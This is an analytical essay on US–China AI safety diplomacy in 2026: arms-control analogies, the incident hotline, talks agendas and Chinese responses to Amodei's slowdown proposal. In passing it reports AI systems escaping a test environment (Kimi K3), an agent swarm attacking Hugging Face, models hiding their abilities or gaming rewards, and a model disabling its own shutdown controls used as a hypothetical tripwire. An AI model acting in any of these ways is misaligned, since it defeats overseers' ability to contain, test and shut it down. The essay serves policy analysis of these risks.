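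Beijing's reluctance to import Nvidia's H200 is also weak evidence against the idea that it joins safety talks to get chips, although it may be holding out for better ones or for the tools to make its own. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still reported "a paucity of orders", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

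Third, McGuire argues that China would regard any limit on its AI as arms control, which it distrusts. He cites Chinese military strategists who describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and who think the Soviet Union weakened itself by making concessions. He also says China has a poor record of keeping its commitments, but he doesn't discuss any examples.

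Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander reply in a Brookings commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), that the talks needn't resemble arms control. They propose regular exchanges between technical experts about how to test models and reduce specific dangers, with neither side giving anything up. That is a good reason to talk, but it doesn't bear on McGuire's prediction, because they leave limits off the agenda and so avoid the question of whether China would accept real ones.

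His fourth reason is that China never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis. He writes that American and Soviet negotiators had achieved nothing of substance on nuclear weapons before the crisis, but agreed on a hotline and a partial nuclear test ban within nine months of it. Chinese leaders have no comparable memory of nearly causing a catastrophe. This is plausible, though it rests on a single case. Gewirtz credits Mythos with changing minds in Washington, and Lee describes a similar shift in Beijing. This suggests that a smaller shock can at least get governments talking, though agreeing to talk is much easier than agreeing to a test ban.

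### Whether a wider American lead would help

McGuire concludes from these premises that Washington has three options. It could loosen export controls and hope that China behaves well once it has caught up. It could wait for an AI disaster frightening enough to change Beijing's priorities. Or it could apply "maximum pressure" by closing the loopholes in the controls, which he thinks would extend the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. He estimates that China will produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026, so it depends heavily on those loopholes.

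He prefers the third option because he thinks a large American lead would make Chinese leaders see American AI as a grave threat. They would then accept limits on their own models in exchange for even modest limits on American ones. They would also be more likely to comply, for fear that the US would use its superior AI to catch them cheating.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that a wider American lead would make China bargain sincerely. China has been far behind the United States in nuclear weapons for decades. RSIS cites estimates of about 500 Chinese warheads in January 2024 against 3,708 American ones. By McGuire's own account, being behind didn't make China willing to negotiate, and China instead enlarged its arsenal, from about 350 warheads in 2021. It responded similarly to chip controls, with a huge programme to make its own chips. The American and Soviet record isn't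 encouraging either, because the first limits on their long-range nuclear missiles came in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up.

One possible answer, from McGuire, is that a few hundred warheads can deter an attack however many the other side has, so China could accept having fewer. A country with much weaker AI might have no such protection, which would give it more reason to bargain. The reaction to Mythos fits this, because Beijing became more interested in talks when it faced a dangerous American model that it couldn't use. But Mythos may simply have persuaded Chinese officials that such models are dangerous, which would explain the reaction equally well. Knowing how Beijing would have reacted if a Chinese company had built the model first would help show which explanation is right.

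His premises are therefore more convincing than his remedy. China probably does resist limits that would keep it in second place, but greater pressure could lead it either to negotiate or to work harder to catch up. So far, it has more often responded by working harder to catch up.

### AI safety in parallel

Singer and Sheehan agree with McGuire that Washington shouldn't trade chips for Chinese safety promises. Singer adds that a grand bargain to ease the whole AI competition is neither realistic nor desirable. He disagrees with McGuire mainly about how much China has changed since Geneva. His main example is Shanghai AI Lab, whose tests for extreme risks gave results similar to Anthropic's. He concludes that concern about such risks "is no longer one-sided" and that the two governments could now usefully discuss how to test models.

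The laboratory's work shows that China has people who could hold that conversation, but not that Beijing would send them or that its negotiators share their concerns. Singer's evidence is therefore stronger against the complaint that China has no experts than against McGuire's doubts about the government's motives.

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) proposes an approach that depends less on those motives. He doesn't expect binding agreements with real force. Under his proposal, "AI safety in parallel", each country would make its own models safer because it thinks its national security requires this, whatever the other does. Officials and unofficial experts would meet to share warnings about new threats and methods for detecting dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens or evading a human operator's control.

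Safety talks could help a rival build better AI, since learning how to test for an ability can help a developer create it. Sheehan would judge each exchange by weighing its effect on safety against its effect on capability. If a technique made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, he would want even an adversary to have it. Where the details are too sensitive, the two sides could discuss testing in more general terms.

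On ChinaTalk he gave a practical reason to accept some of this risk. He said Chinese companies' tests for frontier risks were far below the American level, partly because the companies already had so many government rules to follow. A Chinese model that helps someone design a pathogen endangers Americans too. If a Chinese laboratory learns a better test and uses it for its own reasons, Americans benefit even if the officials who arranged the exchange were hoping to get chips.

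Sheehan wants the talks to build confidence "in their understanding" of the technology and its risks, which doesn't require trusting the other side's intentions. An American official can't verify a Chinese assurance that Beijing takes a danger "very seriously". But Sheehan thinks detailed discussion often makes it obvious whether the other side has thought hard about it and worked on safeguards. An official gives evidence of real work by explaining how a laboratory tests whether its models hide their abilities, what went wrong and what the laboratory changed.

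Talks would be a useful test of China's awareness and effort, but not of whether it would make significant sacrifices. A government could also send a few impressive scientists whom its ministers ignore. Sheehan concedes that understanding doesn't guarantee action, and would combine what Americans learn from the talks with an analysis of China's interests. He also says Washington should walk away if Chinese officials only want to bargain over chips.

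McGuire and Sheehan reach different conclusions about the talks, but both want a narrow agenda that excludes export controls. McGuire thinks talks now can at best build relationships for later negotiations, whereas Sheehan thinks they can make models safer in the meantime.

Some Chinese experts want something similar to Sheehan's approach. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue* (2026) summarises their views, which it says aren't official policy. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and recommends technical exchanges on safety testing and joint or parallel exercises. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also wants to compare testing methods and share incident reports, but says China wouldn't accept a system that the United States had designed alone. She warns against using AI security to justify restrictions on open-source models or scientific exchange.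 McGuire could take her warning as a sign that China would use the talks to weaken American restrictions, but a Chinese expert who wanted cooperation on equal terms would probably say the same thing.

### The nuclear agreement

The clearest diplomatic result so far is a 2024 statement in which Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Earlier, in May 2024, an American official had publicly urged China to match a 2022 American commitment to keep humans in control of these weapons.

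Concordia AI credits the Geneva dialogue with producing this agreement. If that is right, the dialogue achieved more than McGuire or Singer acknowledges. But the link is uncertain, because Washington was already asking for the commitment before the talks, and neither government mentioned nuclear weapons in its account of them.

McGuire calls the agreement sensible but doesn't think it's a model for harder ones, because it didn't constrain China's AI development. MacCarthy and Schonander agree that the two governments didn't trade concessions, but they consider that a strength. Each government had its own reasons to keep humans in charge, so they only had to negotiate when and how to say so. They think later understandings could work the same way. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua wants to extend the commitment to other nuclear powers and add detailed methods for assessing risk.

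The agreement is weak evidence of good faith. Any leader would want to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons, so an insincere government would have joined the statement almost as readily as a sincere one. The agreement also leaves a lot of room for AI. Sun says a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, so software might still select and interpret the warnings a leader relies on to make the decision.

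McGuire also predicted that nuclear weapons would be "a class of one", meaning that neither country would willingly give up the advantages of AI in any other military field. Bessent's account of the November 2026 Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen seems to contradict this prediction. According to AsiaOne, he said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. But *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, doesn't mention a military agreement. On AI, it reports Xi saying only that the two countries should guard against its security risks and keep it under human control.

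Even if Xi agreed to everything Bessent described, he gave up little, because a human who approves the start of a major operation counts as involved even if AI chose the targets and planned the attack. If the two governments published a text that ruled out some use of AI their armed forces wanted, that would be much stronger evidence against McGuire's prediction.

### The talks of 2026

Official talks on AI resumed because of Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. Gewirtz thinks Mythos had made the Trump administration take AI safety more seriously. Sheehan said he had no inside information, but his impression was that the Americans were pushing the topic. After the visit, the two governments announced that they would set up a dialogue. Bessent said its purpose was to keep powerful models from terrorists and other non-state actors. The Chinese announcement gave no details, but ahead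 of the visit China's ambassador in Washington had spoken of checking the brakes before setting off.

Bessent said talks could begin within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to start. On 24 September, a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson said the first AI dialogue had taken place during the latest round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

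McGuire had warned against this kind of mixture. Negotiators who handle AI safety, tariffs and trade disputes together can easily offer progress on one in return for concessions on another. But the arrangement is no better evidence about China than about the United States, whose lead official is the Treasury secretary. MacCarthy and Schonander had heard in July that Beijing might send Cai Qi, a member of the Party's top leadership body. Sending him would have suggested that the talks were a high priority, but it wouldn't have made them more technical. The commerce ministry didn't say in its statement whether either side brought AI experts, so the statement doesn't provide a second example to go with Geneva.

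The two governments gave the dialogue more formal standing during Xi's state visit to Washington that week. They agreed to hold another round in November and set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The American and Chinese texts quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are nearly identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name.

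Observers in Washington disagreed about how much the visit had achieved. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, noted that the visit ended without a formal AI agreement and that American officials had announced the incident hotline before the leaders met. Jeffrey Prescott of Carnegie was harsher. In *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* (2026), he cited reports that the hotline might be no more than an understanding that Bessent and a Chinese vice-premier would answer each other's calls, and that China had been "noncommittal" about anything more formal. The Chinese government did confirm the hotline on 26 September, so it had at least agreed to it in principle.

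Prescott blames Trump as well as Xi. Days before the summit, Trump told the United Nations that concerns about AI safety were a hoax. Afterwards he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and claimed that China wanted the same. Even a sincere Chinese government would probably have got little more than a channel and another meeting from a partner who had just rejected regulation. The limited result is therefore consistent with both McGuire's view of Beijing and a much more favourable one.

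玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a Chinese state-media account that often comments on relations with the United States, then described a more ambitious agenda. It said a person close to the Chinese negotiators had told it that both sides planned to move on to specific problems in November. Its article *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* suggested three. The governments could agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They could settle which incidents to report, how quickly, and what would happen if one side failed to report. And they could give China and other countries a fuller part in AI governance.

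Export controls aren't on this list, which is mild evidence against McGuire's view of what Beijing wants from the talks. The idea of consequences for failing to report also demands more than anything either government had announced. But a media account can suggest such ideas without risking anything, and Beijing can bring up chips elsewhere in the trade consultations.

In a speech a week before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Singer and Sheehan had recommended something similar. Then, three days before Xi and Trump met on 19 November, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips again, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

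This was only a partial trial of McGuire's policy of combining pressure with dialogue, because Washington still licensed sales of the H200. If China valued the AI talks only as a way to loosen export controls, it now had less reason to continue them, yet Xi called for more communication on AI risks. But he had other reasons to keep the meeting friendly. He was hosting a summit of Pacific leaders, and the trade truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027, according to Michelle Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. How Chinese negotiators respond in later AI talks, where they have less to gain from courtesy, will be more informative.

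It isn't clear whether the planned November round took place. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as scheduled for that month, and neither government seems to have announced a separate meeting. Trump and Xi may have treated their meeting in Shenzhen as a substitute, or the round may have been postponed. The two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

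The incident channel could eventually provide better evidence of good faith than the summits have. When the Chinese model Kimi K3 escaped a test environment in August, the testers were British, so Beijing had no secret to disclose. If a similar escape happened inside a Chinese laboratory and nobody abroad knew, reporting it to Washington would embarrass a leading company and give American hawks an argument for tighter controls. A prompt and detailed report would therefore be hard to explain unless Beijing wanted the channel to work. Silence would show little, because an insincere government would almost certainly keep quiet and a sincere one might too.

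## Whether China would slow AI development for safety

Reporting an AI accident to a rival risks embarrassment, but slowing AI developers means giving up revenue, economic growth and possibly military strength. The rest of the world gets the added safety without giving up anything. Willingness to accept such losses is therefore the hardest of the five tests. If China agreed to a real slowdown and kept to it, that would be far stronger evidence of concern than saying it worries about losing control of AI, which any government can do, because leaders who didn't believe in the danger would have little reason to accept the losses.

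Refusing a slowdown is also better evidence of how seriously a government takes AI risk than a statement of concern, but how much better depends on the offer. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is holding back too. A worried government might turn down a slowdown because it expected the other side to cheat, or because the terms would leave it permanently weaker.

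American arguments about whether China would slow AI development often leave out the terms of a slowdown. In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears: America must slow down to keep control of AI, but it can't unless China does, and China won't. He adds that many people who make this argument admit they aren't experts on China. Their claim that China won't slow down was partly tested in September 2026, when the head of a leading American company proposed a slowdown and Beijing responded within two days.

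### Amodei's proposal

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing AI development. The first is that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

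He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about deception or loss of control from them. Now, he argues, even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger.

His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to do this regardless of what its competitors did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". Training would continue, but companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and evaluators would confirm that they had.

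Amodei's plan calls for China's cooperation at the third step, but he wanted Washington to act against Chinese developers well before that. According to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), he asked the US government to block sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to Chinese buyers, and to stop Chinese companies from smuggling in chips or renting computing power in other countries. He also wanted action against Chinese companies that train their models on the outputs of American models.

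These demands were part of the slowdown plan, which in effect asked China to fall further behind and then cooperate. Amodei thinks American companies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows, so a longer lead would leave more time for safety. He warned that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", as quoted in The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026).

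Amodei (2026) kept this position in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He welcomed the incident channel that Trump and Xi had agreed on, but still wanted coordination with China alongside export controls. He also called pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build it first. Chinese readers who disliked the first essay would have found little in the second to reassure them.

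### The official reaction

On 14 September a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson warned that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition will only disrupt the process of global AI governance", as quoted in The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). The spokesperson took no position in that sentence on whether AI companies should slow down.

State media were more explicit. Sheehan and Zhuang translate a Global Times article that called the essay a "Cold War script" with hidden provisions for containing China. Editorials in Global Times and China Daily described Amodei's plan as a way to hold Chinese companies back and then use the lead to write international rules without China. They also accused American companies of smearing China to justify export controls, enormous spending and regulations that would keep out American competitors.

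Even so, some of the hostile coverage treated the risks as real. In the Global Times report *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, Chen (2026) argued that a country that won the race would still face AI's dangers, and that cooperation was the only way forward. Two days later, Qi quoted Chinese experts who thought that both the Americans calling for a slowdown and those opposing one wanted to contain China. Neither article shows much about what Chinese leaders believe, since Global Times was writing in English for foreigners.

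In June and July, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies said that safety might require slower development. According to Sheehan and Zhuang, these statements got some coverage in mainstream Chinese media but no official response. Officials attacked the idea only after Amodei combined it with chip controls and a warning about the Communist Party, which suggests that they were angry about his stance on China rather than about slower development.

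The comparison is imperfect because Amodei's plan was more detailed and he published it less than two weeks before Xi's visit to Washington, when Beijing had extra reason to respond. Chinese suspicion also predated the essay, so a politer one might have met distrust too. Thorbecke reported on 10 September that the state-media account Yuyuan Tantian had already warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China.

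On the day the foreign ministry complained of fearmongering, TC260 released version 3.0 of its Framework, which warned that self-improving AI might develop beyond human control. That warning was close to Amodei's first reason for slowing down. TC260 must have drafted most of the document before he published his essay, so it is unlikely to have taken the concern from him. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said there was "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government, according to The News International.

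Wagner is right that TC260 shares Amodei's concern about the danger, but TC260 did not accept the slowdown Amodei proposes. The document in which it acknowledged the danger also calls innovation the first priority.

### What Sheehan and Zhuang found

Most early commentary on China's view of a slowdown relied on the foreign ministry and state media. For their study, published on 19 November, Sheehan and Zhuang also looked at the Chinese technology and business press and drew on conversations with people in Chinese AI policy. They found a wider range of opinion than the official statements suggested.

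Much of the business coverage was fairly factual, reporting AI executives' various views on pacing and describing the different camps. The Party can impose a line on the press, so neutral coverage suggests it hadn't made opposition to a slowdown compulsory. It might also mean propaganda officials didn't think the subject was important enough to need a line.

Many Chinese sceptics questioned Amodei's motives, as did some Americans. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He asked why the industry should be allowed to police itself.

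A DeepSeek researcher, Liu Shengyu, went further in a blog post that spread widely in China. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), a ChinaTalk article, translates the post. Liu writes the low-level code that makes chips run AI models efficiently, and he expected AI to match him at it within a year. He reasoned that other companies would end his career even if he stopped working, so "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too". He also feared that a few companies, especially Anthropic, would keep the best AI for themselves. A slowdown that preserved Anthropic's lead would make that fear worse. Liu disliked the race itself, so his distrust of the man proposing to slow it isn't evidence that he was careless about AI. But the harms he described were lost work and concentrated power, and he didn't discuss an AI system escaping control.

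Other Chinese sceptics doubted that pacing was feasible. This doubt is also common in the United States, even among people who take the proposal seriously. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Anton Leicht of Carnegie points out that the industry hasn't agreed on what to limit. It could be models' abilities, the computing power used for research, or the share of resources that companies spend on new systems instead of existing ones. Singer adds that the science of verifying such limits is still at an early stage.

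Sheehan and Zhuang report from private conversations that some influential members of China's AI policy community were increasingly concerned about frontier risks and interested in pacing as one possible response. Like the Chinese experts who join Track 2 dialogues, these people may be unusually worried. Sheehan and Zhuang write that the wider technical and policy community is "in no way embracing pacing".

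Sheehan and Zhuang conclude that this community, much like its American counterpart, is sceptical of a slowdown but doesn't reject it outright. The comparison fits the sceptics better than the supporters. Altman and Elon Musk, who run two of Anthropic's main American competitors, publicly welcomed Amodei's proposal, whereas the Chinese support that Sheehan and Zhuang found was mostly private. This doesn't prove that American executives are more worried, because a company near the front has less to lose by calling for a slowdown. It can keep its position if its rivals slow down too.

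The distinction between scepticism and rejection matters because sceptics could change their minds. Someone who doubts that anyone can verify a slowdown might support one if the methods improved, and someone who distrusts Amodei might accept a plan from another source. Singer similarly thinks the government's refusal probably reflects geopolitics, and that it may reconsider as Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

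One such sign had already appeared. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) lists Moonshot's Kimi K3 among the models that acted outside the intended limits of safety tests. Kimi K3 escaped in August, and the foreign ministry still dismissed Amodei's essay a month later. One incident without serious damage is a weak test of Singer's prediction, but if Chinese models caused several serious incidents and official attitudes stayed the same, his explanation would be much harder to defend.

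### The case that Beijing will refuse

Lian Jye Su of the research group Omdia told reporters that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. Su described AI as a "core sovereignty capability" that Beijing won't put at risk after spending years narrowing the gap, according to The News International. Some analysts also see export controls as a slowdown that Washington has already forced on China, which would mean Amodei was asking Beijing to accept a second one.

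Su's prediction is plausible, but it only covers a pause on American terms. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) similarly argues that China will reject any deal that keeps it permanently in second place. But he thinks Washington could get a mutual agreement by threatening to throttle China's progress and offering to give up the throttling in return. Under Amodei's plan, by contrast, the controls would stay in place even if China cooperated.

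Better evidence against a slowdown came two weeks after Sheehan and Zhuang's article, when Gao Wen said at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December that "development is paramount" and that China shouldn't restrict it "simply because of one concern or another". Faisal (2026), summarising a South China Morning Post report in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, adds that Gao wanted regulation to focus on making AI systems trustworthy.

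Gao, who co-wrote the 2021 paper on the catastrophic risks of AGI, also sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy. Unlike the foreign ministry, he objected to limits on development itself. Carnegie has argued that scientists of his rank influence the leadership. If so, his influence now works against a slowdown.

His position may be consistent with his earlier warning. In 2024 he described AGI as a distant possibility, and he may still think so. He may also believe that better safeguards would be enough. But his case shows why we can't tell from a scientist's past statements about catastrophe what he would give up to avoid it.

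Gao speaks for himself, and press coverage can make such remarks sound more official than they are. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026), for example, reports remarks by experts, not leaders.

Many Chinese officials may see no need to choose between safety and speed. The Singaporean broadcaster CNA reported in September that Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable. The law scholar Wen Yuheng expressed a similar view in a state television interview reproduced in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). He favoured a "dynamic balance" in which safety requirements rise if an innovation proves riskier and fall if it proves safer. He argued that this wouldn't hold back innovation, because unsafe innovation does more damage and may not be worth much to society.

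Wen's approach could slow AI development in practice if the requirements became strict enough. A developer that had to prove its model wouldn't resist being shut down might wait months to release it. But nobody could tell in advance how much delay Chinese regulators would accept, and their existing rules have required little such proof for frontier risk.

Concordia AI's brief of 23 September covered the pacing debate, the new Framework and the coming talks with Washington. The headlines of its two October briefs cover the next steps in those talks, ByteDance's new safety department, DeepSeek's work to stop agents from gaming their rewards, and Moonshot's limits on hacking. These are signs of effort and, in Moonshot's case, of a small sacrifice, but none is a commitment to slow down, and all are compatible with companies developing models at full speed.

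### The statements MIRI collected

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, favours an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. A halt would require China's agreement, so MIRI has a strong interest in showing that agreement is possible. In July 2026 it published a memo of Chinese statements it considers promising.

Some Chinese statements about AI risk are stronger than the remarks foreign analysts usually quote. MIRI cites Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, who told the Security Council in 2023 that AI must not become "a runaway wild horse" and that people should be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". At the same meeting, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences warned that AI could cause human extinction. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang said in 2025 that reckless competition between countries would lead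 to a "gray rhino", an obvious and severe threat that people ignore.

The memo is strong evidence that some people in authority in China have heard of loss of control. It also shows that senior officials have called for international cooperation over several years, which would be surprising if they opposed it on principle. But MIRI was looking for hopeful statements, so the memo can't show how common they are, and a collection of Chinese statements about speeding up AI could easily be longer.

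Very few of the 12 entries concern slowing AI development, and only one mentions a pause, in reference to Zeng's signature on the 2023 open letter. Zhang's "stop button" is a way to stop a system, which a government can want while building new systems as fast as possible. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, whom MIRI quotes on the need for trust, has since recommended technical exchanges and called a sweeping framework unrealistic.

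The official statements are more useful as evidence of the kind of agreement China might consider. They repeatedly refer to the United Nations and to broad consensus, which would give China a part in writing the rules. Amodei proposed that democracies agree among themselves first, so China's rejection of his plan doesn't refute MIRI's hope for a different one.

A halt would also have a serious disadvantage for China, because if everyone stopped at today's level, China would stay in second place. MIRI's quotations don't address this.

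### What a refusal can show

A country that is behind might distrust a slowdown whatever it thinks of the risk. Suppose Chinese models are six months behind American ones and both countries progress at the same pace. If both stop, China stays six months' worth of progress behind throughout the halt. If both slow to half speed, the gap in ability stays the same, but China needs a year instead of six months to reach the current American level.

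Now suppose American companies slow to half speed while tighter chip controls slow China to a quarter. After a year, the American lead has grown from six months' worth of progress to nine. The numbers are invented, but this last case is the closest to what Amodei proposed. A Chinese official could believe everything he wrote about rogue AI and still object because China would fall further behind.

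This defence has a limit. If Chinese leaders thought that continuing at the current pace would probably kill everyone, they should prefer a safe second place to a dangerous race. Refusing even an unfair plan therefore suggests that their fear isn't that great, though it doesn't show that they are indifferent to the danger or willing to ignore it.

Beijing did not turn down a formal offer from Washington. Amodei runs a company and can't commit the American government to anything. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) urged both governments to discuss pacing at their September dialogue, but the published results were an incident channel and another round of talks. There's no public sign that American negotiators asked China to slow down.

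President Trump wouldn't have backed such a request. The day after Amodei published his essay, Trump likened critics of AI to "very negative forces", as Chen reported. He later wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and called efforts to constrain the technology a "sick conspiracy" that would only benefit China, according to SCSP and the German Marshall Fund. Global Times meanwhile told its readers that a slowdown was a plot against China.

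Trump refused to slow AI development, but his government still took some safety precautions. It had set up a nominally voluntary review of models before release, and by November the White House was recommending embedded evaluators. China's refusal to slow down likewise doesn't by itself show that it will ignore frontier risk, although the comparison doesn't show that China is careful either.

Some responses to the proposal would have been much better evidence than the ones Beijing gave. The likelihoods in this table are rough judgements.

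| Possible Chinese response | If leaders are seriously worried | If they are indifferent | Public record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denounce the chip controls | Very likely | Very likely | Happened |
| Call for cooperation in general terms | Very likely | Likely | Happened |
| Offer a mutual slowdown with inspections, if Washington drops the controls | Fairly likely | Unlikely | No sign |
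| Hold back a leading Chinese model after it fails a test for loss of control | Possible | Very unlikely | No sign |
| Tell Chinese developers to speed up while American ones slow down | Unlikely | Fairly likely | No sign |

An observer would learn almost nothing from the first two responses. The third would test whether distrust of American motives was the real obstacle, because it would remove the part of Amodei's plan that Beijing attacked. The inspections are essential because without them China could promise to slow down, carry on as before and use the time to catch up.

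The absence of the last response is mild evidence against the hawkish view, because a government intent on winning at any cost would see an American slowdown as a chance to overtake. However, such a government would also have good reason to order that response in secret.

Wagman's proposal suggests a more realistic test of China's seriousness than an immediate slowdown. She recommends that the two countries agree on warning signs and enforceable brakes, which wouldn't require mutual trust. For example, they could agree to suspend training on any model that disabled its own shutdown controls. A government indifferent to the risk could easily sign this if it expected never to report such a model. It would be much less willing to let outside evaluators into Chinese laboratories to look for one, because the evaluators might learn commercial secrets and find something that would force a leading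 company to stop training.

On 20 November Trump said he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails" for AI, as jacquesthibs reports. The Chinese record of their meeting gives little detail. These guardrails could be anything from another hotline to the kind of inspections that Wagman's plan would need, and only agreeing to inspections would show that either leader was willing to make a significant sacrifice.
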